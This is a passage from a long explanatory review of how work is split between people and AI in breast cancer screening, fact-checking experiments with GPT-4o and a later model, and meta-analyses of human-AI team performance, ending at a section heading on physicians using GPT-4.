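MASAI gives a second reader to the scans the AI rates most likely to show cancer, but its rule takes no account of where radiologists do better than the AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed CoDoC, an algorithm that uses past cases to learn where clinicians do better. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis. It then uses each new scan's AI score to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the scan to clinicians who work without AI.

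Suppose the AI clears every scan below some threshold score. Passing one of these scans to clinicians helps if they catch a cancer and does harm if they raise a false alarm. CoDoC therefore defers to them at score *z* when

λ · *C*(*z*) > (1 − λ) · *F*(*z*).

Here *C*(*z*) is the share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians catch. *F*(*z*) is the share of all healthy scans that have this score and that clinicians wrongly flag. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Above the threshold, where the AI would recall the woman, deferring to clinicians helps when they clear a healthy scan and does harm when they dismiss a cancer.

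Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 100 of them have cancer. A band of scores just below the threshold contains 10 of the cancers and 396 healthy scans. Clinicians would catch 6 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flag 79 of the healthy scans. *C* is then 6% and *F* is 0.8%, so CoDoC defers to clinicians if λ is above about 0.12, meaning that finding one more cancer is worth at least 13 false alarms.

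Cancer is rare, so a small set of past cases contains few cancers at each score, and many cut-offs may fit it equally well. CoDoC smooths the data first, which leaves a single choice of cut-offs. Smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets, but it helped on an American one with only 26 cancers to learn from.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on records of 25,856 British women screened between 2012 and 2015. When CoDoC passed scans to the usual double reading, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. CoDoC therefore achieved synergy on past data. An earlier rule from Vara's researchers, on which PRAIM's tags and warnings are based, did too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening* reports that they tested it on about 1.2 million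 German mammograms. Their AI alone did worse than radiologists, but dividing the scans between the two gave better results than either achieved alone.

Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, describes the settings of these tests as hypothetical. The clinicians in the British records had read every scan, so the test can't show whether they would read differently if they received only the scans deferred to them. The test of the allocation rule for chest X-rays has the same limitation.

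Sometimes no such rule can help. CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but not on the two most accurate. For those two, the researchers gave the rule an unfair advantage by letting it use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitting it directly to the test cases. Even then, the rule gained almost nothing. A clinic could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to take deferred cases.

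### When the score is wrong

An AI that radiologists trust can badly mislead them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. But the researchers had prepared the suggestions, making the first 10 right and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. Real products are wrong far less often, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

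AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Under MASAI's rule, when the AI scores a scan with cancer too low, one radiologist reads it instead of two. Suppose each radiologist independently catches 71% of such cancers without AI.

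| Who reads a cancer that the AI has missed | Chance that someone spots it |
|---|---|
| Two readers without AI | 1 − 0.29² = 92% |
| One reader who can't see the AI's output | 71% |
| One reader who sees that the AI has marked nothing | 39% |
| Nobody | 0% |

Routing therefore doesn't protect against this kind of error, and it removes the second reader who might have corrected it. Hiding the AI's output from the remaining reader would help, although anyone who knows the rule can infer that the score was low from being the only reader. The table overstates the danger, because two radiologists often miss the same cancer and the eye-tracking study used an unusually high share of AI errors. In MASAI, interval cancers did not clearly increase, so the extra cancers detected elsewhere probably made up for any missed this way.

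Cancers with low AI risk scores are not rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective Norwegian study, found that version 1.7, the one MASAI used, scored 13% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers below 10. Version 2.1 halved the share for screen-detected cancers but left the share for interval cancers unchanged. A better score may therefore do little to help find the cancers that are hardest to see.

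The "normal" tag might have falsely reassured radiologists in PRAIM. Among scans with that tag, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. This difference could easily be chance, since there were so few cancers and the comparison wasn't adjusted for who read the scans. Even if it is real, the loss is much smaller than the gain from the safety net. The safety net also guards against wrong marks, because radiologists see a mark only after making their own judgement. They rejected just over half of the warnings, though nobody yet knows how many of those scans contained a cancer.

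### Trials and decisions in 2026

A Spanish trial published in March 2026 went further than MASAI by leaving low-risk scans without any human reader. Two radiologists with AI support read the remaining scans, so the trial, like MASAI, combined routing with display. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls also rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the researchers ran standard double reading in parallel, so women still had that protection if the AI wrongly cleared them.

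Denmark already uses AI in its screening programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and readers' workload fell by a third. These figures come from ordinary practice, not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

A cut-off that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where its output did not affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's cut-off. A programme that routes scans by score would have to check for such shifts, since an outdated cut-off could send too many scans that show cancer to only one reader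 or none.

Cost may lead programmes to automate more than any trial has tested. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, a modelling study, found that replacing both readers with AI was the most cost-effective choice. Adding AI to two readers gave the largest health gain but was not worth its cost. The estimated savings are modest, at about £26 million a year, and the paper cautions that gains in accuracy may shrink in routine use.

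England is running its own trial, EDITH, before changing its programme. The trial began in November 2026 with £10 million of funding and, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will read every scan. According to Zhang's report for the news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current system. If EDITH compares two equal groups and interval cancers are about as common as in MASAI, its estimate will be roughly two and a half times as precise as MASAI's, which would be just enough to distinguish a 12% reduction in interval cancers from no reduction.

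## Fact-checking: computing the best split and testing it

Each screening trial tested only one of the many rules a programme could use. Running a trial for every combination of cut-off and way of showing people the AI's score would cost far too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used one experiment to compute the best rule and a second to check it. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

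Participants judged whether claims from the *FEVEROUS* dataset (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) were true or false. Annotators wrote each claim from a Wikipedia passage or table, and a different annotator then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim. One claim, for example, names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown* and lists the pen names of the author of the original story. Agarwal and colleagues removed unsuitable claims, which left 41,969, of which 65.4% were true.

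The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. For each statement, the researchers took the probability it assigned to answering "true" rather than "false". They calibrated these raw scores by sorting them into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

Participants saw the statement, the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, and could look up anything they liked. They set a slider to their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". Afterwards they learned the right answer. Each correct verdict earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities gave a better chance of winning a further $20.

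### One curve and one rule

In July 2024, the researchers had 1,501 American adults, recruited through Prolific, judge 30 statements each. They used the answers to estimate *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability *x* that it is true.

The best rule follows from comparing this curve with the AI's own accuracy. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. Because it is calibrated, it is right with probability *x* in the former case and 1 − *x* in the latter. The best accuracy available for a statement with AI probability *x* is therefore

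*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}.

The AI should decide whenever *V*(*x*) is below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, and a person should decide otherwise. This is a form of selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

Suppose the AI gives one statement a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.5. On the first, the AI's verdict of "true" is right 90% of the time. People were right about 64% of the time at a probability of 0.57 and 79% at 0.81, and extending the line through those points gives about 85% at 0.9. The AI should therefore decide, which avoids about five mistakes per hundred such statements. On the second statement, the AI's verdict is right only half the time, while *V*(0.5) is 0.62, so a person should decide.

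The AI alone did better than people with its help when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and worse in between. Overall, people with the AI's help scored 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone, because their losses on the statements where the AI was confident offset their gains on the others.

Someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would never score below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, since they could always copy its verdict. Automation improves accuracy in this experiment only because people overruled the AI when they should have followed it. The rule also leaves out the value of people's time. Subtracting it from *V*(*x*), as in Bansal and colleagues' formula, would assign more of the statements to the AI.

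### Why to show the exact probability

When a statement goes to a person, the designer must also choose how much of the AI's assessment to reveal. The person could see the exact probability, a rough category or nothing. The best choice depends on whether *V* is convex, meaning that the curve bends upwards. For any two probabilities *a* and *b*, a convex curve satisfies

*V*((*a* + *b*)/2) ≤ (*V*(*a*) + *V*(*b*))/2.

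A vaguer signal groups statements with different probabilities, so people see only the average. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 0.24 and half 0.81. People who see the exact probabilities get 73% and 79% of them right, respectively, or 76% overall. People who see only the average, about 0.52, get around 63% right. If *V* is convex, grouping can never raise accuracy, so people should see the exact probabilities.

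The estimated curve was convex to within sampling error (*p* = 0.96 in a test of convexity). It might not have been if people almost stopped trying whenever the AI was fairly confident, as in Dell'Acqua's theory. *V* could then fall as the AI became more informative, and hiding some of its assessments could help.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recommend instead showing people a simplified signal, with cut-offs chosen to offset their biases. The two recommendations apply to different situations. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's setting, people knew nothing that the AI did not, so the AI would have done best alone, and simplifying the signal made people follow it more. Agarwal and colleagues find something similar in their own data when the aim is for people to agree with the AI as often as possible, with the best signal having two levels and a cut-off at about 0.52.

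### What lets the curve predict untested designs

The participants who produced the curve always saw the exact probability. To apply the curve to other designs, the researchers assumed that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the signal implies, not on the signal's wording or how the designer produced it. For example, people who get no help from the AI know only that 65.4% of all statements are true. Their predicted accuracy is *V*(0.654), or 67.3%, although nobody had yet done the task without the AI.

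The assumption holds if people's own evidence is independent of the AI's, given the truth. People don't have to be rational. They can put too much or too little weight on either source and try harder when the AI is unsure, as long as they respond only to the probability the AI shows them.

The assumption fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, because the person's accuracy can then differ between cases with the same implied probability. Suppose the person and the AI always had the same information. On a statement that the AI rated at 50%, the person would be right half the time. But if the 50% was an average over true statements that the AI rated at 100% and false ones that it rated at 0%, the person would be right every time.

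Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, criticise the method for leaving out this kind of overlap, which they consider central to whether AI helps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also points out that the assumption usually fails when people and the AI share evidence. Here the overlap was small. When people worked without AI, their probabilities had a correlation of 0.20 with the AI's among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Radiologists looking at the same image as the AI would probably show more overlap, so the method might predict less well for them.

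### Five designs, predicted and tested

The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five designs. They fixed the cut-offs in a plan registered on 20 August 2024 as *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each design, in random order.

One design used a three-level signal that showed people a 24%, 57% or 81% chance that a statement was true. These were the averages for statements that the AI rated low, middling and high.

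| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see its probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see the three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
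| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | – | 0 |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Both designs with selective automation achieved synergy, while showing people the AI's probability on every statement achieved only augmentation.

Some of these successes are more impressive than others. Under selective automation, the AI decides more than half of the statements, and the researchers used the calibrated probabilities to calculate its accuracy on them in both the prediction and the result. An error of two points in the people's predicted accuracy would therefore have changed the total by less than one point. The design in which people see the AI's probability for every statement repeats the first experiment, so it tests whether the results replicate, not whether the curve can predict a new design.

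The three-level signal is a harder test. From the curve, the researchers predicted that people would get 73% right when told 24%, and 79% when told 81%. They got 73% and 78%. A simpler method, which assumes that people are as accurate with a signal as they are on the same statements without AI, would have predicted 61% and 74%. People who received only the uncertain statements, and knew how many of those were true, also did about as well as predicted. Past records could not provide this check for CoDoC, the rule for sharing mammograms between an AI and clinicians.

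The largest prediction error was for people working without AI, who scored 1.6 points more than predicted (*p* = 0.02). The error was 2.0 points when the researchers based the predictions on data from the second experiment instead. People probably beat the prediction because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. If people and the AI had shared all their evidence, people without AI should have scored 73.5%. Their actual score of 68.9% is about a quarter of the way from the method's prediction to that extreme. The error matters most for estimating how much AI helps when a person must make every decision. The predicted gain was 6.2 points, but the measured gain was 3.5, partly because people who saw the AI's probability also did worse than in the first experiment.

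### How much the people added

Sending the uncertain statements to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over letting the AI decide everything. This took 20 seconds of human time per statement, averaged over all statements, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct verdict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

Accuracy was only 0.2 points higher when people saw the AI's probability on the uncertain statements than when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). The difference is small because the curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, meaning people do about as well whether they see 0.4 or 0.6. An organisation could therefore send the uncertain statements to people without building a display for the AI's output. This would also save some time, partly because the best cut-offs for that design give the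 AI slightly more of the statements.

If people must make every decision, the AI's help is valuable, but it can be simple. People who saw the three-level signal did as well as those who saw exact probabilities. The researchers calculated that adjusting the designs to each participant's skill, effort or confidence would also have brought little improvement.

All these designs send information only from the AI to the person. To see how much that restriction hurt performance, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to combine people's stated probabilities with the AI's. It scored 75.3%, only 0.4 points more than the best design they had tested. But people had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their own, so this doesn't show how much it would help to ask for their judgement first.

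Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a design in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who doesn't know the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. Using people's recorded answers from ten datasets, which included deepfake videos and news headlines, they calculated that this would beat giving people AI advice in all ten, by about 4.5 points overall. The main reason is that people who disagreed with a correct AI changed their minds only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. The design needs that second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues didn't compare it with selective automation, so it isn't clear which is better.

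### Too much faith in their own evidence

People who do worse than the probability the AI shows them may trust the AI too little or themselves too much. Either error could produce the same curve *V*, so the best design is the same for both, but a training course would have to address the error they are actually making.

The participants were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers used answers given without AI to estimate how good the participants' own evidence was. They then compared how people combined that evidence with the AI's probability to how Bayes' rule would combine them.

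Agarwal and Moehring's earlier study of radiologists used an updating model in which a weight of 1 on each source is correct when the evidence is independent. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. The radiologists had given the AI 0.26 and their own evidence just under 0.9.

Suppose half of all statements are true. The AI gives one statement a 70% probability of being true, and a person gives it 35% based on their own independent search. Bayes' rule combines these into 56%, so the right verdict is "true".

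| | With the fact-checkers' weights | With the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42% | 42% |
| Weight on the AI corrected to 1 | 46% | 58% |
| Weight on own evidence corrected to 1 | 51% | 40% |

Both sets of weights lead to the same wrong verdict but need different corrections. The fact-checkers need to learn that their own searches are less reliable than they think, while the radiologists need to give the AI more weight. In the fact-checking data, correcting people's view of their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 of the 2.2 points available from perfect updating, while correcting their view of the AI would have added only 0.1.

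In this example, a yes-or-no verdict depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Persuading the fact-checkers to double the weight they give the AI would therefore also correct their verdicts, but it would make their stated probabilities even more extreme.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess, since the two groups did different tasks with different AIs. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the radiologists' two weights became nearly equal after the researchers calibrated their probabilities. The researchers did not preregister the fact-checking analysis, in which they assumed that all participants combine evidence the same way.

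Other data are compatible with both distrust of the AI and overconfidence. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 workers answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or a weaker model, and estimated that they gave the AI only about a quarter of the proper weight. Their model has no separate term for overrating one's own evidence, so a worker who did that would appear to distrust the AI.

A designer might try to offset people's stubbornness by exaggerating the AI's probabilities. The researchers calculated that the best exaggeration would report 100% whenever the AI's actual probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people took these reports at face value, accuracy would rise to 74.7%. Once they learned what the reports meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for unexaggerated probabilities, because the exaggeration had removed information.

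### Less effort when the AI is confident

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, and they were less likely to search for evidence. On average, though, the AI had a modest effect on effort. Participants who saw its probability used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% for those who worked without the AI.

This did little damage to the quality of people's own evidence. Judged on that evidence alone, their accuracy fell by an estimated 0.1 points overall, which is within sampling error. The clearest loss, 2.7 points, was on statements that the AI rated below 25%. Under the best design, the AI decides those statements anyway, so people make less effort mainly on statements where their effort isn't needed.

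The measurement is more direct than Dell'Acqua's because the researchers recorded effort at every level of AI confidence and estimated its effect on people's evidence. But participants earned money for each right answer and saw the result after every statement. Fact-checkers who earn a fixed wage and rarely learn of their mistakes might reduce their effort more than the participants did.

### A much better fact-checker

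Once *V* is known, computing the best split for another AI requires only that AI's calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web search on. The table compares it with GPT-4o on the same 5,000 statements. The figures that involve people are predictions, since no participant worked with Sol.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
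| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, the best split beat full automation by more than two points. With Sol, the gain is less than half a point, even though people still receive about one statement in seven. A better AI gives fewer statements a probability near 50%, where people helped most. Most of the statements people still receive have probabilities near the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69, where a person is barely better than the AI.

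At the same time, requiring a person to decide has become a worse option. Having people make every decision with GPT-4o's help was slightly better than leaving everything to GPT-4o, but having them do so with Sol's help would be 3.4 points worse than leaving everything to Sol.

That comparison assumes that people would use Sol's probabilities the same way they used GPT-4o's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives the same outcome in theory: if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, automation eventually outperforms people working with AI. People who learned to accept the AI's verdict when it is confident would avoid the loss, but they would contribute little on those statements.

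The calculation also assumes that people's knowledge adds as much to Sol's as it added to GPT-4o's. This is doubtful because the participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so part of their advantage on uncertain statements must have come from looking things up. Sol can search too, and if it is still unsure afterwards, a person with the same search engine may well be unsure too. The predicted gain comes from people being two or three points more accurate than Sol on the statements they receive. The method's prediction was already off by 2.0 points in a milder test, so the gain from involving people could be zero.

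Faulty labels also weaken the estimate of Sol's own accuracy. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share holds for all of Sol's apparent errors, its true error rate is about 5% instead of 13.6%, though with a sample of 20 it could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Faulty labels make people look less accurate than they are too, and some of the statements that the rule sends to people may have no clear answer.

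Such labels are unsurprising in this collection. Aly and colleagues had pairs of annotators label the same claims and measured their agreement at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 when both annotators had picked the same evidence. Their disagreements often came from miscounting the cells of a large table, overlooking one false detail in a long claim or failing to find the relevant page.

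The way the researchers questioned Sol may have made it look less accurate too. They had to ask it to state a probability, because models that reason before answering don't readily provide the probability of each possible answer. When they questioned GPT-4o this way, its accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 67.5%. Sol could also look more accurate than it is, since it could have found the labelled collection online, but then its answers would presumably have matched the labels more often.

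Without web search, Sol scored only about 80%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The study tested earlier leading models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the models had stored 95% to 98% of them, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without first reasoning about the question. Reasoning recovered many of those facts, but not all.

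The researchers added the comparison with Sol after the experiments. Their July 2024 plan, also titled *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed simulating only AIs weaker than GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released models newer than Sol, and if they are more accurate on these statements, people have even less to add.

### Amateurs checking an encyclopedia

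Without AI, the people in this experiment got 68.9% right, only 3.5 points more than they would have scored by answering "true" every time. Professional fact-checkers would probably do better, which would raise *V* and send more statements to people. How they would use the AI is harder to guess, since the radiologists were also professionals and gave their AI little weight.

The statements were also unusually easy for an AI to look up, because Wikipedia contains the evidence for all of them. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their claims don't cover true facts taken out of context, a common way of misleading people. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) argues that checking real claims takes background knowledge that AI systems working alone lack, and describes an AI system that based its argument on an inauthentic source. A journalist who recognises such a source has contextual information that the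 participants, who relied mainly on Google and Wikipedia, did not have.

The participants also had no stake in the answers. If a claim had been about a politician they supported, they might have followed the AI only when it agreed with them. Their accuracy would then depend on which side the claim favoured as well as on the AI's probability, so a single curve could not predict it.

A fact-checking organisation would therefore need to estimate *V* for its own staff and claims. If its staff already see a calibrated probability for every claim, it could draw the curve without running an experiment, using records of that probability, their verdict and the right answer. Getting the right answers would take the most work, since someone would have to establish them more reliably than the annotators did for the 12 faulty or ambiguous labels.

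## When human–AI teams do worse than the better of the two

In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw GPT-4o's probability for every statement did better than people without it, but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

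### The average result

The 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, because many tested several arrangements or measured performance in several ways. Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Using *g* puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale, but it doesn't show whether a difference matters in practice.

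| The team compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Difference if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 6.4 points higher |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 | 3.0 points higher |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 2.3 points lower |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 | 11.4 points higher |

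To reliably choose the better of the two over a team, an organisation has to know which one is better. If it has to guess, it gains 0.23 over the team when it is right and loses 1.14 when it is wrong, so it would have to be right more than 83% of the time (1.14/(1.14 + 0.23)) for guessing to beat using the team. This figure is rough, because it combines two separately estimated averages and ignores the cost of people's time. But it suggests that a team can be a sensible choice for an organisation that doesn't know how good its AI is.

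Results also varied widely around the average. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The augmentation figure is probably too high, because statistical tests suggest that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. The same tests found no such bias in the synergy figure.

### Who was better alone, and at what kind of task

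Team performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. On average, teams outperformed both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so the negative overall average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

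| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a simpler explanation also fits. People usually start from their own judgement and let the AI change some of it. The AI's advice helped more where people were weaker, adding 14 points on hotel reviews and 9 on birds. But people started 18 points behind the AI on hotel reviews, so even with its advice they finished 4 points behind it. On birds they started 8 points ahead, and the advice increased their lead to 17.

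The type of task mattered too. The average *g* for synergy was −0.27 when people chose among set options or gave a number, and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the gain on creative tasks alone is not (interval −0.09 to 0.48), since it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each answered the whole question.

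### Corrections and spoiled answers

When a person overrules an AI on a yes-or-no decision, they either correct an error or introduce one. The team is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the person corrects 4 of its 10 errors but spoils 6 of its 90 right answers. The team gets 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone, even though the person caught 40% of the errors and kept 93% of the right answers. To improve on the AI, the person would have had to be right in more than half of the cases where they overruled it, but they were right in only 4 of 10.

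More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*,

which is higher than *a* only if

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When an AI is right 60% of the time, the person working with it has 1.5 chances to spoil a right answer for every chance to correct an error. At 90% accuracy the person has 9 such chances for every error, and at 99% the person has 99. The next table shows the results when the person in the example works with different AIs, always correcting 40% of errors and spoiling one right answer in 15.

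| AI alone gets right (of 100) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 72 |
| 75 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 88 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 92.8 |

The team's score rises with each better AI, but the team goes from scoring 12 points above the AI alone to 6 points below it. The person is equally careful throughout. In practice, people may overrule a better AI less often, which would reduce the deficit, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

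The recruiters who worked with an 85% accurate AI failed this test because, per 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of its answers and spoiled about 18 that had been right. When a question has more than two options, the person can also replace one wrong answer with another. This doesn't affect the score, so corrections must still outnumber spoiled answers, but the person no longer has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI.

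Passing this test doesn't guarantee synergy, because the team must also beat the person working alone. It does so only if the AI's advice fixes more of the person's errors than it introduces.

### Rare errors that cost a great deal

The count treats every mistake as equally harmful. In *Peer Review Information*, the file of reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published with the meta-analysis, one reviewer objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare but serious errors. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system, and a comparison of average scores would miss the benefit of preventing such errors.

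We can include this benefit in the count by weighting each correction and each spoiled answer by its consequences. In the 90% example, the person is worth having if correcting an error prevents at least 1.5 times as much harm as spoiling a right answer causes. With the 99% accurate AI, the ratio would have to be at least 16.5. It may well be that high if the AI's errors are missed tumours and the person's are unnecessary follow-up scans. The reviewer's argument therefore works only if the AI's errors are much worse than the ones people introduce, or if people rarely change the AI's right answers.

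Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are, but the experiments they collected mostly reported overall accuracy. Some tested people on as few as 15 images, which would hardly ever include an error that occurs once in a thousand cases. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish whether people are good at catching such rare errors.

The reviews changed the paper in other ways. The first version submitted covered only 25 papers from a single year. It also included new experiments with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, but the researchers later dropped them. They had also called an improvement over people alone "weak synergy". A reviewer pointed out that Google and Microsoft Word also improve people's work without anyone calling it synergy, and suggested the term "augmentation". Another reviewer asked for separate results depending on whether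 people or the AI did better alone, because combining the results hid important information.

### One arrangement, mostly with older AI

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The negative average is therefore mainly a finding about advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work, and their results differ:

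| Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapists give feedback on the features the AI uses, then the AI assesses the patient | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| The AI classifies the images it expects to do better on and passes the rest to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI writes a summary and a person edits it | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |

The average *g* for these experiments is 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is weak evidence about dividing work in general. In the editing experiment, people who started from the AI's draft wrote worse summaries than people who started from nothing.

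The age of the AI also matters. Average synergy was −0.59 with simple statistical models and −0.02 with deep-learning systems, the kind behind modern image classifiers and language models. It was about −0.5 in experiments published in 2020 and 2021 and close to zero in those from 2022 and 2023. From this trend, one might have expected newer AI to bring synergy within a few years.

The newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dated October 2026, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone (augmentation of 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy of −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure comes from just the 54 experiments that tested AI alone, which may differ from the much larger number that didn't. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changes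 the figure to −0.20.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked a further 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring but small. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments presumably used now-outdated models.

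Synergy was higher in teams where people and AI handled different parts of the work than in other teams (*p* = 0.031). This fits the case for dividing tasks, but the researchers tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways.

### Physicians using GPT-4 for diagnosis

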